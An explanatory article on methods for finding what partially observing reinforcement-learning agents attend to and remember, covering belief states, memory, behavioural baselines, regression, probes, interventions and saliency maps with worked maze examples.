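# How to find out what a reinforcement learning agent attends to when it sees only part of its environment

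## Partial views, memory and what it means to attend

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Over many attempts, training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. In many tasks, the observation shows only part of the surroundings. For example, an agent moving through a simulated building might get an image of only the room it is in. Researchers who want to know what such an agent responds to must examine both the current observation and whatever the agent has kept from earlier ones.

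The running example is a small maze from Farama Foundation's *Maze*, a simulated training environment in which the agent has to reach a red box. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. It observes a colour image, 80 pixels wide and 60 high, showing the view from its position in the direction it faces, so walls often hide the box. The only reward is for reaching the box, and it equals 1 − 0.2 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed). The agent receives 0.9 if it gets there halfway through its allowed steps and 0.8 if it gets there on the last one.

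The agent's policy gives the probability of each action. At a junction, it might give 0.7 for turning left, 0.2 for turning right and 0.1 for going forward. Its value function estimates the reward still to come, usually multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.9 twenty steps ahead counts for about 0.74. A neural network usually computes one or both of these functions, and a landmark in the maze may affect either.

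### The partially observed decision process

The standard formal description of such a task is the partially observable Markov decision process, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought from operations research into artificial intelligence. In slightly simplified notation its parts are:

- S, the set of states. A state holds everything that matters for what happens next: in the maze, the walls, the place of the box, and the agent's position and heading.
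- A, the set of actions.
- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, a), the expected reward for taking action a in state s.
- Ω, the set of possible observations, here all the images the maze can produce.
- O(o | s), the observation function: the probability of observation o in state s.
- γ, the discount factor.

The agent receives observations, not the state itself. Together with its actions, they form a history o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ, where oₜ is the present observation. A policy that uses only oₜ must behave the same way in every place that looks the same, which Kaelbling and colleagues call "hardly a promising approach". Some randomness in its choices helps a little, because it keeps the agent from looping forever, but acting well requires some use of the history.

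The history grows without limit, so theorists replace it with a summary called the belief state: a probability for each possible state, given everything the agent has observed and done. The belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the agent has it, no further detail about the past would improve its estimate of where it is. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) = O(o | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

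The sum predicts where the action has taken the agent. Multiplying by O(o | s′) then shifts probability toward the states that make the new observation likely. The divisor makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the maze has two identical corridors, A and B, that enter the same cross-passage from opposite sides. The red box is then to the left for an agent coming out of A and to the right for an agent coming out of B. Each episode begins at the mouth of one corridor or the other with equal probability, and the only landmark is a blue door at the mouth of A. The images are noisy, so the agent gets a picture with a blue door 80% of the time at the mouth of A and 10% of the time at the mouth of B. If the first image shows the door, the belief in A becomes

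(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.40 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.89

If it does not, the belief in A falls to 0.10 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.18. The agent then walks forward and the door leaves the picture. Every later image is equally likely in both corridors, so the belief stays at 0.89 until the junction. An agent that remembers this belief can turn left and be right 89% of the time. Without any memory, it sees only a junction that looks the same from either side, and does no better than chance.

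Here the moves always succeeded, so the sum over s had little effect. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example where it matters. Four squares lie in a row, the goal is the third, and the other three look identical. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise carries the agent west. The agent starts with a belief of one third in each of squares 1, 2 and 4. After one move east without reaching the goal, the beliefs are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second such move, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent has the same blank view throughout, but its belief shifts a long way because its own moves and the absence of the goal are also evidence.

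### How agents carry the past

An agent needs T and O to compute a belief exactly, but a trained agent normally has neither and relies on some kind of learned memory instead. The simplest kind is frame stacking, in which the network receives the last few images together, often four. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) distinguish tasks where this is enough from tasks where it is not. A stack is enough for their version of Breakout with a disappearing ball, because reward depends on a fixed number of recent observations. But in their navigation task, the stretch of observations that matters grows with the length of the episode, so a stack of any fixed size eventually loses something the agent needs.

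The T-maze isolates the problem. A cue at the start of a corridor indicates which way to turn at the far end, and no later observation repeats it. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp, 2026) uses a corridor of length 75, compared with 10 in the original benchmark. The agent has to remember one bit for the whole corridor, long after the cue has dropped out of a four-frame stack.

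A recurrent network can store that bit. It keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state h, and updates it at every step from the previous hidden state, the last action and the new observation: hₜ = u(hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). The belief update has the same form, bₜ = f(bₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) starts from this parallel and finds that hidden states come to carry more information about the relevant beliefs as training proceeds. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, though. Training on reward alone favours whatever summary leads to good actions, which may be much cruder than a belief.

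A transformer instead keeps past observations in a stored context and recombines them for each decision, using numbers called attention weights. In agents built on language models, the stored context may be a collection of written notes. *Belief Memory* (2026) objects that such notes usually record a guess from partial evidence as a settled fact. In the corridor example, the agent would write down "corridor A" and leave out the 0.89.

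Some of the memory may also lie outside the agent. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) trained agents without recurrent memory to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid, with a view from above of the nine cells around them. When the shortest path was visible on the floor, an agent with 16 weights per action collected more reward than an agent with 64 weights and no path. A ready-made path is more like a signpost than a memory, but the study also tested a path that forms as the agent moves, which records where the agent has been. An agent's behaviour can therefore reflect the past even when its network stores nothing about it. Memory can also be unnecessary because an agent that always follows one route may never meet two places it needs to tell apart.

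### Three kinds of view

Much of the classic work on what agents attend to did not use a first-person view. The PyPI package *miniworld maze* offers the same maze in all three usual forms, which makes the differences easy to describe.

| View | What the image contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| First-person | The scene ahead, in perspective | Whatever is behind the agent, behind a wall or outside the picture; distances, except as apparent size suggests them |
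| Agent-centred | A patch of the map around the agent, usually from above | Whatever lies beyond the edge of the patch |
| Full top-down | The whole layout | Whatever a single still picture cannot show, such as motion or a cue that has vanished |

The main divide is between overhead and first-person views, and *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely used library for each. Minigrid draws a flat grid from above and can show either a limited patch or the whole grid, while Miniworld draws rooms in first person. The size of the patch matters a good deal. In *Forager* (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a mushroom-gathering world, the experimenter can widen the agent-centred window until the whole layout is visible. Unlike in a first-person maze, objects in Forager never block the view of other objects.

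The word "egocentric" in a paper's title does not necessarily mean that the agent had a first-person view. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) defines an egocentric frame as one in which the player's own figure stays at a fixed place in the picture, and an allocentric frame as one in which the world stays fixed. An overhead window that moves with the player is egocentric by this definition, and the agents in that study had such a window, reaching five cells in each direction.

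The choice of view changes what agents learn. In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained agents with a recurrent memory to lift objects and put some of them on a bed, then asked them to put down objects they had only ever lifted. Agents with a fixed top-down view of a 9 × 9 grid succeeded in 40% of tests, compared with 60% for agents with a 5 × 5 window centred on themselves and 63% for agents with a first-person view of a 3D room. With only five agents per condition, the last two figures are indistinguishable, but the gap between the fixed and centred grids was statistically significant. Control experiments showed that hiding part of the grid did not by itself produce the gain. The paper's explanation is that perception is easier when the agent always appears in the same place in the picture.

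Field of view also affects exploration. The agents in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) had recurrent memory and could normally see in all directions. Variants that could see only ahead searched more densely close to home early in training, then moved to long-range exploration sooner. Such differences make it risky to apply conclusions about an overhead agent to a first-person one. Some current systems combine both views. *EmbodiedBrain* (2026) gives a vision-language model overhead maps along with the first-person image, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct the scene's geometry from first-person frames alone.

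### Three meanings of "attend"

In everyday speech, attending often means looking, and an agent's looking is open to direct observation. Gilmour, Plotkin and Smith (2021), in *An Approach to Partial Observability in Games*, covered two thirds of the screen in the video game Pong and let the agent choose which third to uncover. When the thirds were vertical strips, it chose the right-hand one, where its own paddle moves, 1,035 times out of 1,930. In a first-person maze every turn is a choice of this sort, since turning changes both the agent's heading and its next image. But a record of where the agent looked leaves open what in the picture made a difference. On that point, "the agent attends to the blue door" can make three separate claims:

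- Sensitivity: the policy's or value function's output shifts when the door's part of the input changes slightly. The method that bears on this is a saliency map, a picture of how strongly each part of the input affects an output by some stated measure.
- Readability: an observer can recover the door's presence from the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. The method is a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen fact from those activations.
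- Dependence: the agent would act differently if the door were absent, or if its memory of the door were. The method is an intervention, a deliberate change to the scene, the input or the activations, made to see whether behaviour changes.

Attention weights do not settle any of the three. They show how one layer mixes its inputs, and later layers may ignore the result.

An agent's value estimates can be sensitive to something that its actions don't depend on. Suppose an agent always picks the action with the highest estimated value, and the door adds 0.05 to the estimate for every action. A saliency map of the value estimates will highlight the door, even though the door doesn't change which action the agent picks. Something like this may be common. Wang and colleagues found that value estimates were sensitive to old frames even in versions of their games where the current image contained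 everything the agent needed.

It is just as easy to construct a policy that depends on the door without being sensitive to slight changes in it. If the door raises the probability of turning left to 0.99995, the policy's response to a slight change in its inputs is about 5,000 times weaker than at 0.5. A map based on slight changes will then be nearly blank, even though removing the door entirely might reverse the turn. A simpler example is a first-person maze in which the door is far behind the agent by the time it reaches the junction. The door is no longer in view, so no map of the current image can mark it.

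*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) measured both gaps between readability and dependence in one network, a vision transformer that counts shapes in still images. The network had no memory and took no actions, but the same reasoning applies to agents. The study used activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one image into a run on another. In the final layers, probes read the count from the patches that contained objects with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those activations left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers the probes did much worse, but copying the activations for a single square from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from one to two. The probes were linear, and the middle layers may well hold the count in a form that a linear model cannot extract, so a poor probe result is weak evidence that a network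 lacks a piece of information.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that information readable from activations can go unused because it may be left over from earlier processing and no later step reads it. An agent may also store a fact but fail to work out what to do with it. *ALER* (2026) reports probing an agent with a writable memory in a T-maze where extra rules, such as inversion, change which turn the cue calls for. The probes recovered the original cue from the agent's hidden state with 98% accuracy, but the required turn with only 70%, or 87% on successful episodes alone. The hidden state nearly always contained the cue, but the agent often failed to work out the turn from it.

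One remedy is to combine the two methods. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises amnesic probing, in which researchers remove the information a probe has found and then measure behaviour. The original amnesic probing work, on language models, found that how accurately a probe can decode a property need not correlate with how much the task depends on it.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that a change in behaviour after an intervention shows that a component matters but not what it does, and that other parts of a network can partly make up for damage. Suppose a researcher erases part of the maze agent's memory and it then turns the wrong way at the junction. That part might have held "there was a blue door", "this is corridor A" or "turn left next", and erasing it would have the same effect in all three cases.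 To test whether it held the turn, the researcher could retrain the agent in a maze where the correct turn out of corridor A depends on a sign at the junction, then copy the memory from one episode into another with the opposite sign. The memory held the turn if the agent repeats its turn from the first episode, and something about the place if the agent turns correctly for the new sign.

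## Reading behaviour before opening the network

A researcher who wants to probe or alter an agent's memory needs some idea of what to look for, and the easiest way to get one is to record what the agent does. The record should include the true state at every step as well as the agent's image and action. In the maze, the true state includes the layout, the agent's position and heading, the red box's location, and when the box was last in the image. The agent never receives most of this information, but the researcher needs it to tell when the agent could see the box, when it could only remember it, and when it had never seen it.

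The next step is to list several hypotheses about what information the agent might be using and look for situations where they predict different actions. Most moves along a route don't distinguish between them. In a corridor, an agent that uses the box's location and an agent that follows the left-hand wall both walk forward. If a route has twenty corridor moves and one junction, two policies that choose different actions at the junction still agree on 20 of 21 actions, or 95%. A fair comparison therefore measures agreement only at junctions.

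### A worked example

Suppose a first-person agent walks up a corridor to a junction, where a box lies in the left or right branch. In every trial, the agent glimpses the box from the corridor entrance. It turns towards the box in 90 of the 100 trials where the box is visible again at the junction, and in 60 of the 100 trials where a wall hides the box there.

Hiding the box clearly matters, since the gap is 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 19 to 41). It is less clear that the agent remembers anything. If it chose at random whenever the box was out of view, its count of turns would differ from 50 by at least ten, in either direction, about 6% of the time. Several other explanations also fit the 60 turns, and only one of them involves a memory inside the network.

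The follow-up trial in the last column distinguishes between them. The researcher shows the agent the box on one side or the other, then steers it through the same moves to the junction, so that its position, heading and every image after the glimpse are identical in both cases. The left arm is always wider.

| What the agent does when the box is out of view | How this gives about 60 correct turns | Left turns in the follow-up: box shown left / shown right |
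|---|---|---|
| Guesses | Luck | 50% / 50% |
| Always turns left | The box was on the left in 60 trials | 100% / 100% |
| Takes the wider arm | The box was in the wider arm in 60 trials | 100% / 100% |
| Turns the way it already leans, having veered towards the box at the glimpse | The lean lasted until the junction in some trials | Equal, because the headings match |
| Remembers the side in a fifth of trials and guesses in the rest | 20 + half of 80 | 60% / 40% |

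If the agent turns left in 122 of 200 trials after seeing the box on the left and in 79 of 200 after seeing it on the right, the difference is 21.5 percentage points, with an interval of about 12 to 31, and only the memory explanation fits. If the two rates are equal, memory of the glimpse has no detectable effect on the turn, and the researcher can distinguish a habit of turning left from a preference for the wider arm by making the right arm wider.

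The fourth explanation is easy to overlook because the information is in the agent's heading rather than its network. If the headings were not matched, a memoryless agent that turns towards the box could pass the follow-up test.

### Comparing the agent with reference policies

A reference policy is a simple rule that the researcher understands and runs on the same trials as the agent. The usual ones are acting at random, following walls, taking the shortest path, and choosing actions from the current image alone.

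Running agents that act at random shows what success rate to expect by chance, which is hard to work out on paper. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a first-person arena for recreating experiments from animal psychology, such as one where a reward drops behind a wall while the agent watches. *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Voudouris, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used this arena to test whether agents track objects that go out of sight. In one task, the goal falls into one of three enclosures, and the agent has to climb the right ramp to reach it. A pool of five kinds of random agent succeeded in only 6.7% of trials, rather than the one in three that the number of enclosures suggests, because most random movement never gets up a ramp.

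The table gives success rates for a hand-written, memoryless rule and for two agents trained with Dreamer-v3, an algorithm that learns to predict how its environment will change. An agent following the rule approaches a goal if one is in view, avoids danger zones, and goes around walls. In the rolling task, the goal rolls to one side of the arena and may end up behind a wall, sometimes after a blackout.

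| Agent | Three enclosures, goal visible | Three enclosures, goal hidden | Rolling goal, visible | Rolling goal, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.5% | 6.7% | 7.2% | 3.1% |
| Memoryless rule | 41.8% | 11.5% | 68.4% | about 48% |
| Dreamer-v3, third curriculum | 1.2% | 0% | 40.6% | 21.4% |
| Dreamer-v3, fourth curriculum | 6.5% | 7.0% | 26.6% | 25.4% |

On the hidden rolling goal, the Dreamer agents succeed seven or eight times as often as random action, but a rule with no memory succeeds about twice as often as they do, presumably because walking around walls turns up many hidden goals. The fourth-curriculum agent does almost as well when the goal is hidden as when it is visible, but this is weak evidence of memory when a rule without memory does better. Voudouris and colleagues therefore required performance above both the random and the memoryless baselines, and concluded that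 only the children they tested, aged four to seven, showed robust evidence of tracking hidden objects.

However, the low scores do not show that the agents lacked memory. The agent trained on the third curriculum passed only 18% of the basic tasks, which require little more than walking to a visible goal, so it may have scored low because it lacked basic skills. Each curriculum also produced only one Dreamer agent, and a second training run might have given different results.

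The two tasks are useful together because different shortcuts solve them. An agent that goes to where it last saw the goal can pass the three-enclosure task, but it fails the rolling task because of the blackout. An agent that heads behind the largest wall will often pass the rolling task, but that rule can't help it choose among the three enclosures, whose walls are equally wide. An agent that passes both tasks therefore cannot be relying on either shortcut alone.

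Wall-following is worth including among the reference policies because even agents trained without vision have learned to do it. An agent that follows walls can find the exit of many mazes without knowing where the exit is. One way to detect this behaviour is to put the goal beside a free-standing block in the middle of the maze, where an agent that keeps to the outer wall will never reach it.

The shortest path serves as an upper limit, but it needs care when the agent has a partial view, since no agent can take the shortest path to a goal it has yet to find. Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, dealt with this by splitting each episode at the first discovery. Their agent had a first-person view and a recurrent memory, and it reappeared elsewhere in the maze each time it reached the goal. They used two measures:

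- Latency ratio: the time taken to find the goal first, divided by the average time taken on later trips. If the agent reaches the goal for the first time at step 300 and for the fourth time at step 600, the later trips average 100 steps and the ratio is 3.
- Distance inefficiency: the distance travelled on later trips, divided by the length of the shortest paths. A value of 1 is perfect.

Distance inefficiency and the latency ratio should be read together. When the goal stayed in one place throughout training, both were close to 1, because the agent took an efficient route and its first trip was about as quick as the rest. Training had already stored the goal's location in the network's weights, so the efficient route was not evidence of memory within the episode.

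Dhiman and colleagues also trained an agent on 1,000 mazes and tested it on a square loop with two routes to the goal. It took the shorter route 50.4% of the time. The recorded paths suggest that the agent tended to set off in whatever direction it was facing when it appeared, regardless of where the goal was.

For some tasks, theory supplies the reference policy. In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) studied when an agent with a partial view of a flat world leaves a patch of food that is running out. By the marginal value theorem, from behavioural ecology, the best time to leave is when the patch's current yield falls to the average yield of the whole cycle, including travel. In their task, the reward on the nth step in a patch is 30 × e^(−0.01n). By this rule, an agent should stay 42 steps if the patches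 are 10 steps apart and 78 steps if they are 40 apart.

The patch also darkens as it runs down, so an agent might leave when the patch reaches a certain shade. Comparing maps with different distances would reveal this, because such an agent would stay equally long on all of them. Fonseca and colleagues report that DreamerV2, an earlier version of the same algorithm, came to stay for times consistent with the theorem, and they attribute this to its learned model of the world. The agents they compared it with also differed in network design and training method, so the comparison does not isolate the model's effect.

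### Regressing choices on what the agent sees and has seen

Pooled counts can hide differences between trials. Sixty correct turns out of 100 might be 35 out of 50 after short corridors and 25 out of 50 after long ones, which would suggest a memory that fades. Logistic regression can handle several such factors at once. For the junction, a suitable model is

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁V + β₂M + β₃(M × d)

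Here p is the probability of a left turn. V is 1 if the box is in view on the left, −1 if it is in view on the right, and 0 if it is out of view. M uses the same coding for the side where the agent last saw the box, but is 0 if the box is in view now or has never appeared. The variable d is the distance, in steps, that the agent has travelled since it last saw the box. β₀ measures any general preference for turning left or right, β₁ the effect of the present view, β₂ the effect of the remembered side, and β₃ how that effect changes with distance. If β₀ = 0, β₂ = 1 and β₃ = −0.05, an agent that last saw the box on the left turns left with probability 0.69 after 4 steps and 0.55 after 16.

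The regression can only separate factors that vary independently. If the box is always in the wider arm, more data won't distinguish a preference for the box from a preference for the wider arm. Turns from the same episode or the same agent tend to resemble each other, so treating them as independent will make the estimates look too certain.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, applied the method to an agent that saw its whole maze from above and sometimes went to a corner instead of the cheese it was meant to find. They took about 5,000 mazes, found the square in each where the routes to the corner and the cheese split, and predicted the agent's choice from three distances. On mazes not used for fitting, the predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting "cheese". Straight-line distance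 to the cheese, which differs from walking distance because of the walls, mattered even after they allowed for walking distance. This suggests that the agent's choice did not depend only on the length of the walk.

The same approach can describe an agent about which the researcher knows nothing else. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, modelled 68 entrants to a competition in the Animal-AI arena from their results on 69 simple tasks. Leaving aside eyesight and random error, their model gives the probability of reaching a reward as

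σ(A − D × (1 + B ÷ 2) + S × X)

where σ is the logistic function, A is the agent's navigation ability and D is the distance to the reward. B is 0 if the reward starts in front of the agent, 0.5 if it starts to one side and 1 if it starts behind. S is the agent's preference for one side, and X is the side the reward is on. One mid-ranking entrant had an estimated ability of 2.5. For a reward at distance 2, the formula gives it a 62% chance if the reward is straight ahead and 38% if it is directly behind. The researchers chose the size of the penalty for starting behind, though, so these figures do not measure how much an agent suffers from losing sight of a reward.

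### ForageWorld

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* combines most of these methods. Its test bed, ForageWorld, is a survival game on a 96 × 96 grid. The agent sees an overhead window of 9 × 11 cells centred on itself, about 1% of the arena, along with its own health, food, water and energy levels. Food comes from patches of cows that run down as the agent eats, and water comes from lakes that never dry up. Predators chase the agent when they have a clear line of sight.

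The game generates a new arena for every episode and starts the agent at the centre, so the agent cannot learn the location of any patch during training. If it reliably returns to patches that are out of view, it must be using information from earlier in the same episode. The reward depends only on the agent's bodily state, so there is no direct reward for exploring or returning to a patch. The agent receives 0.5 per step if health, food, water and energy are all above half, and less as each one falls.

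The main agents had a recurrent layer of 512 units and trained for 3 billion steps, with five training runs for the performance comparisons. They were also trained to predict their own position relative to the start. When the researchers replaced the recurrent layer with one that had no memory, the agents often got stuck in small loops and died much sooner.

The researchers described exploration by measuring how evenly an agent's positions covered the arena, how far it went from the start and how much its direction varied. Early in training, the agents stayed near the start for long periods. After about 20,000 training updates, they began to travel much further. In a new arena, a trained agent looped out from the centre and back, each loop wider than the last and in a new direction. It then travelled fairly directly between patches it had already found, with some exploration in between.

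The researchers next asked why an agent went back to one patch rather than another. They looked at the moment 50 steps before each meal and fitted a logistic regression to 7,978 decisions by five agents, using each patch's history to predict whether the agent chose it.

| Patch history | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Time since the last visit | −0.598 |
| Cows seen there | 0.531 |
| Error in the agent's estimate of its position there | 0.095 |
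| Encounters with predators | −0.093 |
| Earlier meals there | −0.080 |
| Length of earlier stays | −0.064 |
| Earlier drinks there | 0.007 (not significant) |

Agents favoured patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen many cows. The paper also describes a mild preference for patches where the agent had stayed longer, but the coefficient has the opposite sign. The overall fit is modest, as the reported log-likelihood corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.53 for what the agent did, compared with 0.50 for a coin toss.

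A more serious gap is that the regression has no term for the distance to each patch. Recently visited patches tend to be close, so the largest coefficient may partly reflect the agent eating at whatever patch is nearby. The definition of a choice adds to the problem, since an agent that wandered into a patch by accident would count as having chosen it 50 steps earlier.

The researchers trained linear decoders to predict the agent's position from its recurrent state, at various numbers of steps into the past or future. They fitted each decoder on the first three quarters of an episode and tested it on the rest. The decoders beat a baseline built from the agent's average movement when predicting up to 50 to 100 steps in either direction. They could recover position relative to the start but not relative to the agent's own body.

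The paper takes this as evidence of implicit planning, meaning that the network plans without being given a model of the world or a planning procedure. The evidence for memory is good, since memoryless agents did badly and trained agents went fairly directly to patches they had left, but the evidence for planning is weaker. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Bush, Chung and colleagues, defines planning at the moment of decision as roughly "selecting actions by predicting and evaluating their long-run consequences". If the agent's future position can be decoded from its network, that would fit the prediction half of this definition, but it would not show that the agent compared one future with another.

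Even the claim about prediction is open to doubt. When the network was trained without the extra objective of predicting its own position, decoding fell to chance, so the spatial code came from that objective. An agent's present position and heading can already be used to predict a good deal about where it will be 50 steps later. A stricter test would give a second decoder the present position, heading and visible surroundings, and check whether decoding from the recurrent state predicts the future any better.

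In an April 2026 post about *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Riley Simmons-Edler, Ryan Badman and Kanaka Rajan accept that behaviour alone can hardly show how an agent chooses where to go. An agent walking towards food might be following a planned route, deciding at each step from memory, or applying a simple heuristic. A more informative behavioural test would check whether the agent's choices depend on what comes after the next food patch. For example, a thirsty agent might pass up the richer of two remembered patches because the poorer one is on the way to a lake.

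### Why the same path can have different causes

Burden and colleagues tested how well researchers can infer an agent's abilities from its behaviour. One team invented 30 agents with specified strengths and weaknesses and simulated their results on tests of tracking hidden objects. A second team, which knew only the results, described about 75% of the agents correctly. It did well on agents that could track hidden objects and had some other specific weakness, but it failed to spot the agents that imitated the ability, for instance by going to where they had last seen the reward.

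A test that separated those two strategies would have identified some of the imitators, and the blackout task is an attempt at such a test. But each new test rules out only the alternatives that someone has thought of. For example, Burden and colleagues describe a reward that rolls left behind a screen. An agent might find the reward by working out where it went, or by walking forward a certain number of steps and then turning left because training had rewarded those moves.

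Behavioural tests cannot distinguish between two networks that give each action the same probability after every possible history of observations and actions, even if one remembers where the box is and the other remembers only which way to turn. A researcher can still tell them apart by examining or altering their internal activations.

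## Saliency maps of the current view

A researcher can study a single decision by changing a small part of the agent's current image, leaving its memory unchanged, and measuring how much the output of the policy or value function changes. Repeating this across the whole image gives a saliency map. The map can show influences too weak to change the agent's action, which a record of its behaviour would miss.

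The main methods come from research on image classifiers. Researchers first adapted them to agents playing Atari games, which are simple two-dimensional video games. Gilmour and colleagues note that the agents in such studies usually see the whole environment. Some of the methods work less well when the agent has a first-person view.

### Gradients

The gradient of an output with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output changes as the pixel gets brighter. For an output f, such as the probability of turning left, the saliency of pixel i is

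Sᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

If Sᵢ is 0.3, changing the pixel's brightness by 0.01 changes the probability by about 0.003. Gradient maps take little compute because one backward pass through the network gives Sᵢ for every pixel.

Gradient maps are often hard to interpret, though. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) point out in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that the changes a gradient describes may have no physical meaning. Moving the red box or repainting a door changes many pixels together, whereas a gradient may be largest for scattered pixels that would never change on their own. A variant called SmoothGrad makes the maps less noisy by averaging the gradients over several copies of the image, each with small random amounts added to its pixels. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) used 20 such copies of each image in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement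 Learning*.

### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus and colleagues wanted a change that removes information without adding any, so they blurred one small patch at a time. If I is the image, A is a blurred copy of it and M is a mask with values between 0 and 1, the altered image is

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

where the multiplication is pixel by pixel. The mask is strongest at the centre of the patch and fades outwards, so the patch has no sharp edge. Their images were 80 pixels on each side. The blur had a standard deviation of 3 pixels and the mask one of 5.

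The network then receives I′ in place of I, with its memory of earlier frames unchanged. The patch gets one score for the policy and one for the value function:

S(policy) = ½ × Σₐ (zₐ − z′ₐ)²

S(value) = ½ × (V − V′)²

Here zₐ is the logit of action a, the raw number that the network converts into a probability, and the primes mark the outputs for the blurred image. The conversion, called softmax, divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Greydanus and colleagues scored every fifth pixel in each direction, so one map takes 256 runs of the network.

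Suppose the maze agent is at a junction and its logits for left, right and forward are 2.0, 0.7 and 0.1. Blurring the blue door changes them to 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, so the door's policy score is

½ × [(2.0 − 1.0)² + (0.7 − 0.9)² + (0.1 − 0.1)²] = ½ × 1.04 = 0.52

The table compares this with two other patches, and with two other ways of scoring them.

| Blurred patch | Logits (left, right, forward) | Probabilities | Score from logits | Score from probabilities | Fall in probability of left |
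|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.70, 0.19, 0.11 | – | – | – |
| Blue door | 1.0, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.43, 0.39, 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.059 | 0.27 |
| Floor | 2.0, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.70, 0.11, 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Far wall | 1.0, −0.3, −0.9 | 0.70, 0.19, 0.11 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |

The far wall scores highest when saliency is computed from logits, even though blurring it has no effect on the policy. Subtracting the same amount from every logit doesn't change the probabilities, but the formula still counts the change in the logits. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because the maps looked sharper. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by using probabilities.

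But probabilities barely change when the agent is nearly certain. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports that when a tree is right in front of VPT, a first-person Minecraft agent, its probability of attacking is often above 99.99%. One way to avoid both problems is to subtract the average logit from each logit before scoring. The far wall then scores 0 and the door 0.41.

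The best evidence that blur maps can find what an agent uses comes from a test where Greydanus and colleagues already knew what that was. At the top of the screen, they added a few pixels that encoded the action an expert agent would take, then trained agents to copy the expert. Control agents got random values in the same pixels. The two groups looked alike when they played, but their maps clearly differed, because the first group's highlighted the added pixels. This was an easy case, since those pixels showed the expert's action in every frame.

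Greydanus and colleagues' account of a strong Pong agent is less well supported. As the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and hardly marked the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictable movements and needed little information from each frame. However, they blurred only the current frame, and the agent had a recurrent memory, so it could still have remembered where the ball was and how fast it was moving. A low score means that the current image of an object adds little to the information the agent already has. An agent that has been walking towards a box for ten steps might depend on the box's location and still produce a map that doesn't highlight the box.

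### How the settings change the map

Policy and value maps of the same frame can look quite different. When Mott and colleagues blurred frames of Ms. Pac-Man for an agent without memory, the policy map was brightest around Pac-Man, while the value map mostly marked the score display. Brightness can't be compared between the two maps, because the value score depends on the size of the rewards and the policy score does not.

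Some agents, such as a deep Q-network (DQN), have only one set of outputs. A DQN estimates the future reward for each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. A patch can change these estimates without changing the choice of action, as the blue door did when it added 0.05 to every estimate. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) separated these two effects by also measuring the advantage, which is an action's estimate minus the estimate for the state as a whole. They compared five methods on four Atari games. One method, SARFA, comes from *Explain Your Move* (2019) and is designed to pick out effects specific to the chosen action. None of the SARFA maps they looked at marked the score display, but maps from the other methods regularly did.

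The choice of what replaces the removed pixels matters just as much. Huber and colleagues tested how well a map ranks pixels by hiding the entire image and uncovering it 84 pixels at a time, starting with those the map ranked highest. If the ranking is good, the agent's original output should return quickly. For the Pac-Man agent's value estimates, maps made by blacking out patches scored 3.08 when the hidden pixels were black, compared with 0.53 for a random ranking. When the hidden pixels were random noise, the same maps scored 0.54, compared with 0.85 for a random ranking. Scores varied widely between frames, but the maps did much better than chance only when the hidden pixels were black. Blur was supposed to reduce this dependence, but Huber and colleagues found that it was also sensitive to the fill.

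An object's saliency score depends on what replaces the object. For example, the agent may respond strongly when a black square replaces a door but hardly at all when a patch of matching wall does.

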